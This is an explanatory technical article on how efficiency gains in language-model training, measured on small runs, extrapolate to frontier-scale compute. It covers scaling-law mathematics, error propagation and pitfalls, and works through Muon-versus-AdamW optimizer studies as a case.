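# Extrapolating algorithmic efficiency gains from small experiments to frontier-scale AI systems

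## What a measured speedup is, and why forecasters apply it to larger models

In machine learning, one training method is more efficient than another if it trains a model to the same performance with less computation. Researchers usually measure the saving on small models, which cost less to train. Forecasters then apply the figure to models that take thousands or millions of times more computation. Some savings stay the same at that scale, while others grow or disappear.

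The Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, is a typical case. After its introduction in 2017, developers changed many details, including how the network encodes the position of a word, which mathematical function its units apply, and how the training procedure adjusts the network. Albert Gu and Tri Dao compared the updated Transformer with the original while testing their own rival architecture, Mamba. According to the forecasting post *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, the updated recipe needed about 6 times less compute to predict text equally well. The largest models in that comparison had 1.3 billion parameters. The simplest forecast for a model a hundred times larger is that the speedup will again be 6. The post argues that this is too high, since gains of this size often shrink as models grow, but reports finding no clean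 comparison at the larger scale to settle it.

### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text.

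Loss is the model's average prediction error on text held out from training. To compute it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, then average over the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, which nobody expects because text is not fully predictable.

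Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP. A common approximation is 6 × parameters × tokens. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes four more operations per parameter, making six. The start-up Magic uses this formula in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), noting that it omits some operations whose number depends on the length of the text sequences. For GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15×10^23 FLOP, compared with the usual figure of 3.14×10^23.

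By this formula, a hundredfold increase in parameters, as in the opening example, means a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, because developers normally increase the training text along with the model. A standard rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. At 1.3 billion parameters, that means 26 billion tokens and about 2×10^20 FLOP, which matches the largest runs in Gu and Dao's comparison. At 130 billion parameters, it means 2.6 trillion tokens and about 2×10^24 FLOP.

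### The efficiency multiplier

The efficiency multiplier is the compute the old method needs to reach a given result, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. If the old method takes 10^20 FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and the new one takes 5×10^19, the multiplier is 2. On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, the multiplier is the horizontal gap between the two curves, measured as a ratio.

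In much of the literature, the same quantity is called compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. The term comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which applied it to improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, and measured the result by benchmark scores. The idea is older. In 2020, OpenAI found that a 2019 network could match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute.

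A fair measurement compares each method at its best. A commenter under *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* describes choosing a target loss, then varying the model's size and shape and the amount of data to find the run that reaches the target with the least compute. The experimenter repeats this search for several targets, then does the same for the other method. If the experimenter tunes the new method carefully but leaves the old one at its defaults, part of the measured speedup comes from the difference in tuning.

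Even a fair multiplier describes only one level of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A published figure such as 6 is one value of that function, and it also depends on which old method is used as the baseline.

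A training run's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its efficiency multiplier relative to a fixed older method. If one developer uses twice as many FLOP as another, and its method needs half as many to reach the same performance, it has four times the effective compute. OpenAI's 2020 analysis compared this to adjusting for inflation, because a FLOP achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, much as a dollar's value changes over time.

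The compute saved by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is not equivalent to a larger compute budget. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its parent model, BERT, for 3% of the training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. As the research group Epoch AI points out in its newsletter, a developer also cannot exceed the abilities of its existing models by distilling them.

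### The distance to frontier scale

Published experiments on training methods mostly use between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, used about 5×10^26. Developers do not disclose the compute of their newest models, but Vladimir Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, calculates about 1.3×10^27 FLOP for the largest of 2026. If we round frontier scale in 2026 to 10^27 FLOP, it is 5 million times the compute of the largest runs in Gu and Dao's comparison, and 100 billion times that of an experiment at 10^16. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap between the frontier and an experiment of fixed size grows 25-fold every two years.

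Cost is the main reason speedups are measured on small models and extrapolated to larger ones. Magic puts the cost of a run of about 1.6×10^24 FLOP at roughly $4 million. A run at 10^27 FLOP takes about 600 times as much compute, and a controlled comparison needs two such runs, one of them using a method the developer already believes is worse. Developers therefore extrapolate too, with their own money at stake, when they use small experiments to decide what to train at large scale. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by the news site Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, described such experiments as essential before a lab commits to a long and costly run.

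Forecasters hope for a *scale-invariant* gain, which is the same at every model size. If such a method halves the compute needed at 10^15 FLOP, it also halves it at 10^25, so a single test at any size would be enough to measure the gain. Gundlach and colleagues classify most later refinements to the Transformer as scale-invariant, including the switch to a different activation function (the simple formula that each unit applies to its input).

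A *scale-dependent* gain steadily grows or shrinks with size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical multiplier that rises from 2 at 10^15 FLOP to 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP. The standard real example of a growing gain is the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, widens with compute. The gain from filtering poor text out of the training data may shrink. Filtering helps when compute is scarce, but a model trained with enough compute may do better on the unfiltered text.

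A *scale-specific* gain works only near the model size it was tuned for. One example is a better learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The best value for a model of ten million parameters is usually a poor one for a model of ten billion, so an experimenter who finds a better rate for the small model gets a real speedup there but learns little about the large one. Gains that don't carry over to larger models seem to be common. Magic reports that many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones, and Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said much the same of ideas tried there.

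A test at a single size can't distinguish these behaviours. A multiplier of 6 at 2×10^20 FLOP could still be 6 at 10^27 FLOP, or it could be 60 or 1. Only tests at several sizes begin to separate the possibilities, which is why Magic trains three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute before it adopts a change.

### Hours, dollars and usefulness

A saving in FLOP is different from a saving in time. Chips in a training cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If engineers raise the share of the hardware's theoretical speed that a run achieves from 30% to 40%, the run finishes in three quarters of the time with the same FLOP, so it is 1.33 times as fast but has an efficiency multiplier of 1. Lower-precision arithmetic has a similar effect, since chips perform more such operations per second. Conversely, a method that needs half the FLOP saves no time if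 the chips run at half their former speed, perhaps because they must exchange more data.

Measuring a speedup in dollars mixes in still more factors. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small training program that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at one 600th of the cost. Part of that reduction comes from better methods and part from cheaper, faster hardware. A speedup measured in hours on eight chips also depends on both the method and the chips, so a forecaster who applies it to a cluster of a hundred thousand chips has to extrapolate about hardware as well as learning.

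Loss is also an uncertain guide to what people want from a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported losses on a fixed test set of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major new results in mathematics. Ability rose as loss fell, but nobody could have predicted the mathematical results from the loss. Some methods also greatly improve a model's work without changing its loss, such as training it to reason step by step before it answers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits most of the progress in between to what came after the main training run.

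The multiplier also depends on the test text. Magic compared its own recipe with that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on recent research papers. The multiplier was 120 on computer science papers and 21 on mathematics papers. The higher figure for computer science is unsurprising, because Magic builds models for programming and AI research and weights its data accordingly, but a forecaster who saw only one figure would badly misjudge the other. On benchmarks, the multiplier depends on both the choice of test and the passing score, so the multiplier for reaching 50% may differ from the multiplier for reaching 90%. If the old method cannot learn a task at any budget, the multiplier is infinite and therefore useless.

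### What rests on the extrapolation

Efficiency multipliers are used most broadly to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI estimates in its newsletter that it falls by a factor of several each year, with very wide uncertainty. Multipliers from controlled experiments could explain such a trend and help to project it, but only if they hold at the scale where the trend is measured. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the historical decline came from a few methods whose benefits increased with compute budgets. If they are right, progress would have looked much slower at a fixed compute budget.

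Forecasts of when AI will reach human-level generality have the same problem. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, one of the best known, originally gave a median date of around 2050. The writer Scott Alexander later argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated progress in software. The same issue is part of the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could set off rapid self-improvement. If large gains appear only in large training runs, research cannot fully substitute for more chips.

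Rules that limit training runs by their FLOP are affected more directly. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP, and its drafters say that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would after three years match what 2.7×10^25 FLOP could have achieved at the start, so they conclude that the agreement must also restrict research on algorithms. Forethought replies that if most past gains depended on scale, a hard cap would remain more effective than the threefold figure implies, and the case for restricting research would weaken. The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow while holding algorithms back, because larger runs would make scale-dependent improvements more valuable and easier to notice.

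OpenAI's proposal would avoid the conversion from FLOP by having developers agree on limits defined partly by loss, which already reflects both the compute and the method. Loss is harder to compare between laboratories, since they test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, but it had OpenAI's permission to use the data and uses the same tokenizer.

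## How an efficiency multiplier changes with compute: the mathematics

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute grows. For the old method, take

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

C is training compute in FLOP, and E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited compute. The other term is the excess loss, the part that more compute can remove. The coefficient a sets its size and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. With α = 0.095, ten times the compute removes about 20% of the excess loss. The new method has its own coefficient and exponent but, for now, the same irreducible loss:

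L(C) = E + b·C^(−β)

Both formulas assume that the developer divides each budget sensibly between parameters and tokens.

### Deriving the multiplier

Give the old method a budget C, and let C′ be the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss. Since E appears on both sides, it cancels:

b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β)

and the efficiency multiplier is C divided by C′:

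f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is (a/b)^(1/α) at every budget. If β is larger than α, the multiplier grows as a power of compute. If β is smaller, the multiplier shrinks and, even with a better coefficient, eventually drops below 1, meaning the new method needs more compute than the old one for the same result. A better coefficient raises the budget at which this happens.

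The coefficients are awkward to work with, because a and b are the excess losses at a budget of 1 FLOP. Dividing f(C) by its value at the tested budget C₀ removes them:

f(C) = f(C₀) · (C/C₀)^s, where s = 1 − α/β

So a forecaster needs three things: the measured multiplier, the trend s, and the ratio between the two budgets.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, calculated multipliers in this way for a Transformer that gains extra layers partway through training. Its multiplier over an ordinary Transformer rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55 at 10^20, which makes s about 0.04. On a second dataset, their fitted laws give multipliers of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP, 1.8 at 1.2×10^21 and a projected 2.7 at 10^25. To check the extrapolation, they trained one growing model at 1.2×10^21 FLOP, 8 times the largest fitted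 compute, and its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. This supports the growing model's curve, but the 1.8 also depends on the ordinary Transformer's curve, which they extrapolated to that budget.

### A multiplier of 2, extrapolated ten-million-fold

Suppose an experimenter measures a multiplier of 2 at 10^20 FLOP, and a forecaster wants the multiplier at 10^27 FLOP, roughly frontier scale in 2026. The budget grows by a factor of 10^7. Let the old method's exponent be 0.095.

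| New method's exponent β | Trend s | Multiplier at the tested budget | At 100 times the budget | At 10^7 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | +0.050 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.095 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.090 | −0.056 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

In the first row, 10^7 raised to the power 0.05 is 2.24, and doubling that gives a multiplier of 4.5. In the last row, the growth factor is 0.41, so the multiplier falls to 0.8. It drops below 1 once the budget has grown by a factor of more than 2^18, or about 260,000. A difference of 0.01 in one exponent therefore separates a method with a multiplier of 4.5 from one that a developer should reject.

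The budget in these formulas is the compute spent on the old method. If a developer instead plans to spend 10^27 FLOP on the new method and wants to know how much compute the old one would have needed to match it, the trend is β/α − 1. The results change only a little, to 4.7 and 0.86.

### Small errors in loss, large errors in compute

With exponents this small, the compute required is very sensitive to the target loss. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) state that halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or nearly 1,500 times as much at α = 0.095.

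The same sensitivity magnifies errors. For a pure power law, in which E is zero, a small change in loss dL corresponds to a change in compute dC:

dC/C = −(1/α) · dL/L

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss means about a 40% change in compute. This approximation holds only for small changes, and the exact calculation shows that lowering loss by 2% takes 50% more compute.

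When the scaling law includes an irreducible loss, the denominator on the right has to be the excess loss:

dC/C = −(1/α) · dL/(L − E)

Confusing the pure power law with the version that includes an irreducible loss causes mistakes. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer. At a loss of 3.0, 2% of the loss is 0.06, which is 5.5% of the excess loss (the part above 1.9) and corresponds to about 59% in compute. Putting their exponent into the pure power-law formula would give 22%. The same error in loss also corresponds to a larger percentage of compute as models improve. With the same exponent, an error of 0.01 in loss corresponds to about 10% in compute when the excess loss is 1.1, and 36% when it is 0.3.

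### Could a small experiment tell the cases apart?

The experiment would need tests at more than one budget. Suppose the experimenter also trains both methods with 100 times the compute, and the old method's excess loss at that budget is 1. The new method's loss would be lower by 0.088 if β is 0.100, and by 0.039 if β is 0.090. To distinguish these two values of β, the experiment has to detect a difference in loss of about 0.05.

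Random variation between runs is smaller than that. Retraining a model with a different random seed, which changes its starting parameters and data order, gives a slightly different loss. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 across five seeds for a model of 50 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found 0.008 for a model of 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens. At an excess loss of 1 and an exponent of 0.095, these correspond to errors of about 3% and 9% in compute. With either error, the two outer cases could still be distinguished over a hundredfold range.

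Uneven tuning is the bigger danger. If the new method's hyperparameters suit the small model but raise the large model's loss by 0.025, a growing multiplier will look constant. Chen and colleagues had this problem with one of their smaller changes to the Transformer. When they trained the changed network with the ordinary Transformer's hyperparameters, its loss at the base size rose by 0.0078, and its advantage in the exponent disappeared across the range of sizes. Repeating the runs with new seeds would not have revealed the problem.

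So a careful experiment over a wide enough range can tell growth from decline. Estimating the size of the trend is harder. It takes at least four runs, with each of two methods tested at two sizes. If each run has a seed-to-seed deviation of 0.008 and an excess loss near 1, the error in the exponent difference is about 0.0035. Extrapolated over a factor of 10^7 in compute, that error alone makes the multiplier uncertain by a factor of 1.8 in either direction.

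### Misjudged and unequal irreducible losses

Researchers can't observe the irreducible loss directly, so they fit it along with the exponent, and a change in one can largely offset a change in the other. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) demonstrates this on one set of runs with AdamW, the standard optimizer (the procedure that updates a model's parameters during training). The fitted exponent was 0.048 when the irreducible loss was held near zero, but rose to 0.074 when the irreducible loss was fitted freely, which gave a value of about 1.05 for that loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) similarly found that leaving out the irreducible loss changed an exponent by nearly a factor of two for the Pythia models, a public series of language models.

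An error in the irreducible loss E matters less for the multiplier than it appears to, as long as both methods share the same value. Within the tested range, the multiplier is the horizontal distance between two measured curves and does not depend on E. Setting E too low flattens both fitted curves, but at any given loss it lowers both exponents in the same proportion, so the ratio α/β hardly changes. Published checks are consistent with this. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for models that process images and text, varied the shared irreducible loss by 10% in each direction, and the gap between the exponents stayed between 0.077 and 0.078. Gundlach and colleagues tried values from 1.6 to 2.2 and found that their total efficiency gain depended much less on this choice than on the exponent gap.

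Unequal irreducible losses are another matter. If the new method's is higher by Δ, the multiplier becomes

f(C) = C · ((a·C^(−α) − Δ)/b)^(1/β)

As the old method's excess loss falls towards Δ, the multiplier falls towards zero, because once it reaches Δ, no amount of compute lets the new method match the old method's loss. If Δ is negative, the multiplier grows without limit, eventually in proportion to C.

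Small differences in irreducible loss can greatly change the multiplier at much larger compute budgets. Suppose both methods have an exponent of 0.095, and at the tested budget the measured multiplier is 2 and the old method's excess loss is 1.5. After compute grows by a factor of 10^7, the old method's excess loss is 0.32. The multiplier then falls to 1.2 if the new method's irreducible loss is 0.02 higher than the old method's, or rises to 3.3 if it is 0.02 lower.

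Fits cannot resolve differences that small. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fits separate scaling laws for AdamW and a newer optimizer, Muon, with irreducible losses of 1.732 and 1.806 respectively. At 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the fits predict that Muon will do worse than AdamW, with a loss of 2.573 against 2.571. This gap of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit, which is 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon. The predicted reversal comes entirely from Muon's higher fitted irreducible loss, since its excess loss is lower than AdamW's.

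Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, met the same problem when comparing two positions for the normalization layers, which keep the signals inside a Transformer at a steady size. When each position is fitted with its own irreducible loss, the curve for the older one (post-norm) eventually overtakes the curve for the newer one (pre-norm), at sizes beyond those they tested, but when both share one value, pre-norm stays ahead. They also fitted the same law to independent samples of small runs. The fits agreed near the data, but their irreducible losses varied widely, so comparing two methods far beyond the data amounts to comparing two poor estimates of E.

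A good argument for giving both methods the same irreducible loss is that it is supposed to represent the unpredictability of the text itself, which does not depend on the model. But a method can also stop improving because of its own limitations. For example, a network that sees only a short stretch of text at a time cannot use information from further back, however much compute it gets. Gundlach and colleagues note that the multiplier may be undefined once one method has reached such a plateau. A shared value seems the safer default for two optimizers training the same network, but it is a substantial assumption for two very different architectures.

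### Curves that bend

A single power law may also fit the tested range but fail beyond it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* covers runs from about 4×10^16 to 7×10^20 FLOP. A single power law with an exponent of 0.074 fits the AdamW runs well, but the sum of two power laws fits better. One is steep, with exponent 0.21, and fades early, while the other is gradual, with exponent 0.030. Extended to 10^25 FLOP, the single law predicts a loss of about 1.76 and the double law about 1.84. Under the double law, reaching 1.76 would take roughly four times as much compute.

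If the curves bend, s is no longer constant. At each loss, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the old curve's slope to the new curve's, with both curves drawn on logarithmic axes. A gain that grows while the steep term matters may stop growing once that term becomes negligible. In the same experiments, the gradual exponents of five optimizers all lay between 0.029 and 0.030, which suggests roughly constant multipliers at large budgets. However, if two methods had exponents of 0.029 and 0.030, the multiplier would still change by a factor of 1.7 over a ten-million-fold increase in compute.

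### Measurement error and trend error

A forecast of the multiplier at a larger scale contains two separate errors. The first is the error in the multiplier at the tested scale, which more runs and better tuning reduce. In a typical case, *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a multiplier of 1.55 for Muon over AdamW, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63, or about 5% each way. The interval comes from resampling the best runs and refitting the curves 500 times, and it applies to one target loss inside the fitted range. The second error is in the difference between the two scaling exponents. The paper's fitted exponents were nearly identical, at about 0.05, but an undetected difference of 0.001 would change the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 over a 10^7-fold increase in compute.

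That second error, in the trend, grows with distance. Taking natural logarithms of the formula for f(C) gives

ln f(C) = ln f(C₀) + s·d, where d = ln(C/C₀)

If the errors in the two terms are independent, their variances add:

Var[ln f(C)] = σₘ² + d²·σₛ²

Here σₘ is the standard deviation of the measured log multiplier, and σₛ is the standard deviation of the trend. When the exponents are close, σₛ is approximately the standard deviation of β − α, divided by β. Far from the data, the first term hardly matters, so the standard deviation of the forecast grows in proportion to d, the logarithm of the distance extrapolated.

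The errors are independent if C₀ is the midpoint of the tested budgets on a logarithmic scale and the forecaster fits a straight line to equally reliable measurements. For any other reference point, the formula needs an extra term, 2d times the covariance of the two errors. A badly chosen reference point can greatly widen the range of estimates. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360, then varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% each way. When they held the losses at 10^16 FLOP at their measured values, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficients fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Fixing the coefficients amounts to extrapolating from 1 FLOP, which adds sixteen powers of ten to the distance and means the curves no longer match the losses they had already measured.

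For a multiplier measured at K budgets, each with the same error σ in its logarithm, the standard result for a fitted line is

Var[ln f(C)] = σ² · (1/K + d²/S)

where S is the sum of the squared distances of the tested budgets from their midpoint, again in natural logarithms. Lourie and colleagues use the same algebra for extrapolated losses, and show that errors at the ends of the tested range do the most damage.

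If three tests at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP each have an error of 10%, the fitted multiplier has an error of about 6% at the midpoint, 10^19 FLOP. At 10^27 FLOP, eight powers of ten above the midpoint, the bracket is 1/3 + 32 and the standard deviation of the log multiplier is 0.57. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of 1.8 in either direction, and 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the trend. If only one budget is tested, S is zero and the data provide no estimate of the trend, so the forecaster has to take σₛ from elsewhere, such as the trends of similar methods.

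This variance is still too small, because it assumes that ln f follows a straight line all the way to the target. Bends and unequal irreducible losses break that assumption, and a good fit within the tested range cannot rule them out. A forecaster can allow for them by adding a third variance term, chosen by judgement. If that term has a standard deviation of 0.5, about the effect calculated above for a 0.02 difference in irreducible loss, the total standard deviation in the three-test example rises from 0.57 to 0.76, and the factor from 1.8 to 2.1.

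## Optimizers: a speedup that shrank in one study and held in another

Comparisons of the newer optimizer Muon with the standard AdamW show how hard it is to establish a trend. One group found that Muon's efficiency multiplier fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 as models grew. Another group tested similar models of similar sizes and found that the multiplier stayed near 1.4.

### How the optimizers differ

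After each batch of text, the backward pass computes the gradient, which measures, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. AdamW keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, which smooths out noise between batches, and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Parameters therefore move at similar rates whether their gradients are large or small. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step.

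Most parameters in a Transformer belong to matrices. AdamW treats each parameter separately, while matrix-based optimizers use the matrix structure. Singular value decomposition factors a gradient matrix G into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the gradient in each direction. A few directions usually dominate. The matrix-based optimizer Muon came out of a public contest to train a small model quickly. It averages the gradients and then replaces the result with approximately UVᵀ, so every direction has about the same strength.

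Shampoo, an older method, keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, called L and R. L records how the gradient's rows vary together, and R does the same for its columns. The update is L^(−1/4)·G·R^(−1/4). Without the averaging, the update reduces to UVᵀ, as Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) note in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, so Muon is close to a simplified Shampoo. SOAP rotates the gradient into the directions that Shampoo finds, applies Adam's rule there, and rotates the result back.

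### The claim of a twofold speedup

In February 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) that Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the FLOP, a multiplier of 1.9. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with each optimizer. They searched for the best AdamW hyperparameters and reused them for Muon, after rescaling Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's.

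They had to add weight decay to Muon to get this result. Without it, Muon's advantage shrank as models and datasets grew, because some parameters became too large. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the original learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay finished with a lower loss than both the original and AdamW. A forecast that extrapolated the original's shrinking gain would not have accounted for this fix.

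The fitted curves imply that Muon's twofold advantage shrinks slightly as compute grows, although it is often described as steady. The exponents are 0.054 for AdamW and 0.052 for Muon, which makes the trend s about −0.04. Extrapolating from the largest tested budget, about 3.5×10^20 FLOP, to 10^27 FLOP lowers the multiplier from 1.9 to 1.1. The published exponents have only three decimal places, and rounding alone could put the multiplier at 10^27 FLOP anywhere from 0.8 to 1.4.

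### A decline from 1.4 to 1.1

Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tested claims of this kind in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the standard 20 tokens of text per parameter.

They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. Doing this for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they fitted formulas for how the best settings vary with model size and data, and used the predicted settings. When they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

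To calculate a speedup, they fitted AdamW's loss at each model size as a function of the number of tokens D:

L(D) = E + a·D^(−b)

E, a and b are different for each model size. They then took the loss another optimizer had reached and solved for the number of tokens AdamW would have needed to reach it:

speedup = D(AdamW) / D(new optimizer)

With the model size fixed, training FLOP are proportional to tokens, so this ratio is also an efficiency multiplier.

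No optimizer achieved a speedup above 1.4. The matrix-based ones reached 1.3 to 1.4 on the smallest models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where their benchmark scores were no better than AdamW's. At a fixed model size, however, their speedup grew with the amount of data. Plotting speedup against compute alone mixes these two opposing effects, and the forecast depends on how a future developer divides compute between parameters and tokens.

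A 10% saving is also close to the limit of what such an experiment can measure. With an exponent of 0.095 and an excess loss of 1, as in the earlier examples, it changes the loss by only 0.009. If Muon's predicted settings gave a loss 0.003 above the best, as AdamW's did, its true multiplier would be about 1.14 instead of 1.10.

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) also found advantages that faded, though not the same ones. They trained about 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters and ranked 11 optimizers by final loss. At 720 million parameters, SOAP beat AdamW up to the standard amount of data, but AdamW overtook it in longer runs. Muon without weight decay got worse as models grew, while Moonshot's version performed consistently. The best results came from AdEMAMix and MARS, two modifications of AdamW that still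 treat each parameter separately.

The two benchmarks disagree about which optimizers are best and about whether SOAP benefits from more data. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to batch size, the number of tokens processed before each update. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of at most about 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. In the smaller batches, gradients are noisy and the extra averaging in AdEMAMix and MARS helps. Semenov and colleagues also tuned near the standard amount of data and mostly kept those settings for longer runs. When they retuned a 124-million-parameter model for a longer run, SOAP and Muon came closer to the leader, so some of the fading may be due to settings tuned for shorter runs.

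### A steady 1.4 with rules for scaling the settings

In December 2025, Qiu and colleagues proposed that matrix-based optimizers lose their advantage when researchers adjust hyperparameters incorrectly as models grow. Their fix starts with the maximal update parameterization (μP), a set of rules for adjusting initial parameter values and learning rates to a network's width (the number of units in each layer).

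Each output of a layer is a sum over its inputs, so if an update changes every parameter by the same amount and the changes reinforce one another, doubling the width doubles the change in the output. μP sets the learning rate so that each step changes every layer's output by about the same amount at any width. For AdamW, the hidden-layer learning rate must therefore be proportional to 1/width. Muon fixes the strength of its update in every direction, so its learning rate for square hidden matrices can stay constant.

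Qiu and colleagues found that, for all the optimizers they tested, weight decay should shrink the parameters at each step by a fraction proportional to 1/width. AdamW usually calculates this fraction as the learning rate times a fixed setting, so the fraction falls automatically when the learning rate falls with width. Muon's learning rate does not fall with width, so the same fixed setting makes its weight decay too strong in wide models.

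They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and used the rules to set the hyperparameters of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo had multipliers near 1.4 at every size. When the learning rate and weight decay stayed constant across sizes, the advantage quickly disappeared. When Muon followed the rule that suits AdamW, with both settings proportional to 1/width, its multiplier at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. To check the rules, they doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models, and none of these changes lowered the loss.

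So incorrect scaling can produce a decline like the one Wen and colleagues reported, though this doesn't prove that it did. For Muon, they adjusted only the learning rate with model size, because their tests had classified its other settings as insensitive to scale. In those tests, they ignored differences of up to 0.0064 in loss, or about 7% in compute under the same assumptions as before. The whole gap between multipliers of 1.1 and 1.4 corresponds to 0.023 in loss, so an unsuitable weight decay could explain part of the decline.

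μP does not guarantee a multiplier of 1.4, either. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) combined Muon with μP on models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that it needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, which is a multiplier of 1.11 to 1.18.

### How experiments produce false speedups and false declines

An under-tuned baseline is the simplest cause of a false speedup. Several papers that reported twofold gains had trained AdamW with the settings OpenAI published for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and got up to a twofold speedup on a 100-million-parameter model. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found the same problem with the reported benefit of a weight-decay schedule proposed for Muon. Tuning ordinary weight decay eliminated about 90% of that benefit. The remainder grew with model size, but the largest model had only 94 million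 parameters, so this is weak evidence about large models.

Comparing models before training ends is also misleading. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss then falls quickly, by an amount that depends on the optimizer. Wen and colleagues found that loss curves could cross several times during this phase. Moonshot's largest comparison has this weakness. Moonshot trained two copies of a 16-billion-parameter model, one with Muon and one with AdamW, and compared them after 1.2 trillion tokens of a schedule designed for 5.7 trillion, before either learning rate had reached its minimum. The Muon model scored 37.2 on a programming test, against 29.3 for the AdamW model, but the two were almost level on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 60.4 and 60.2.

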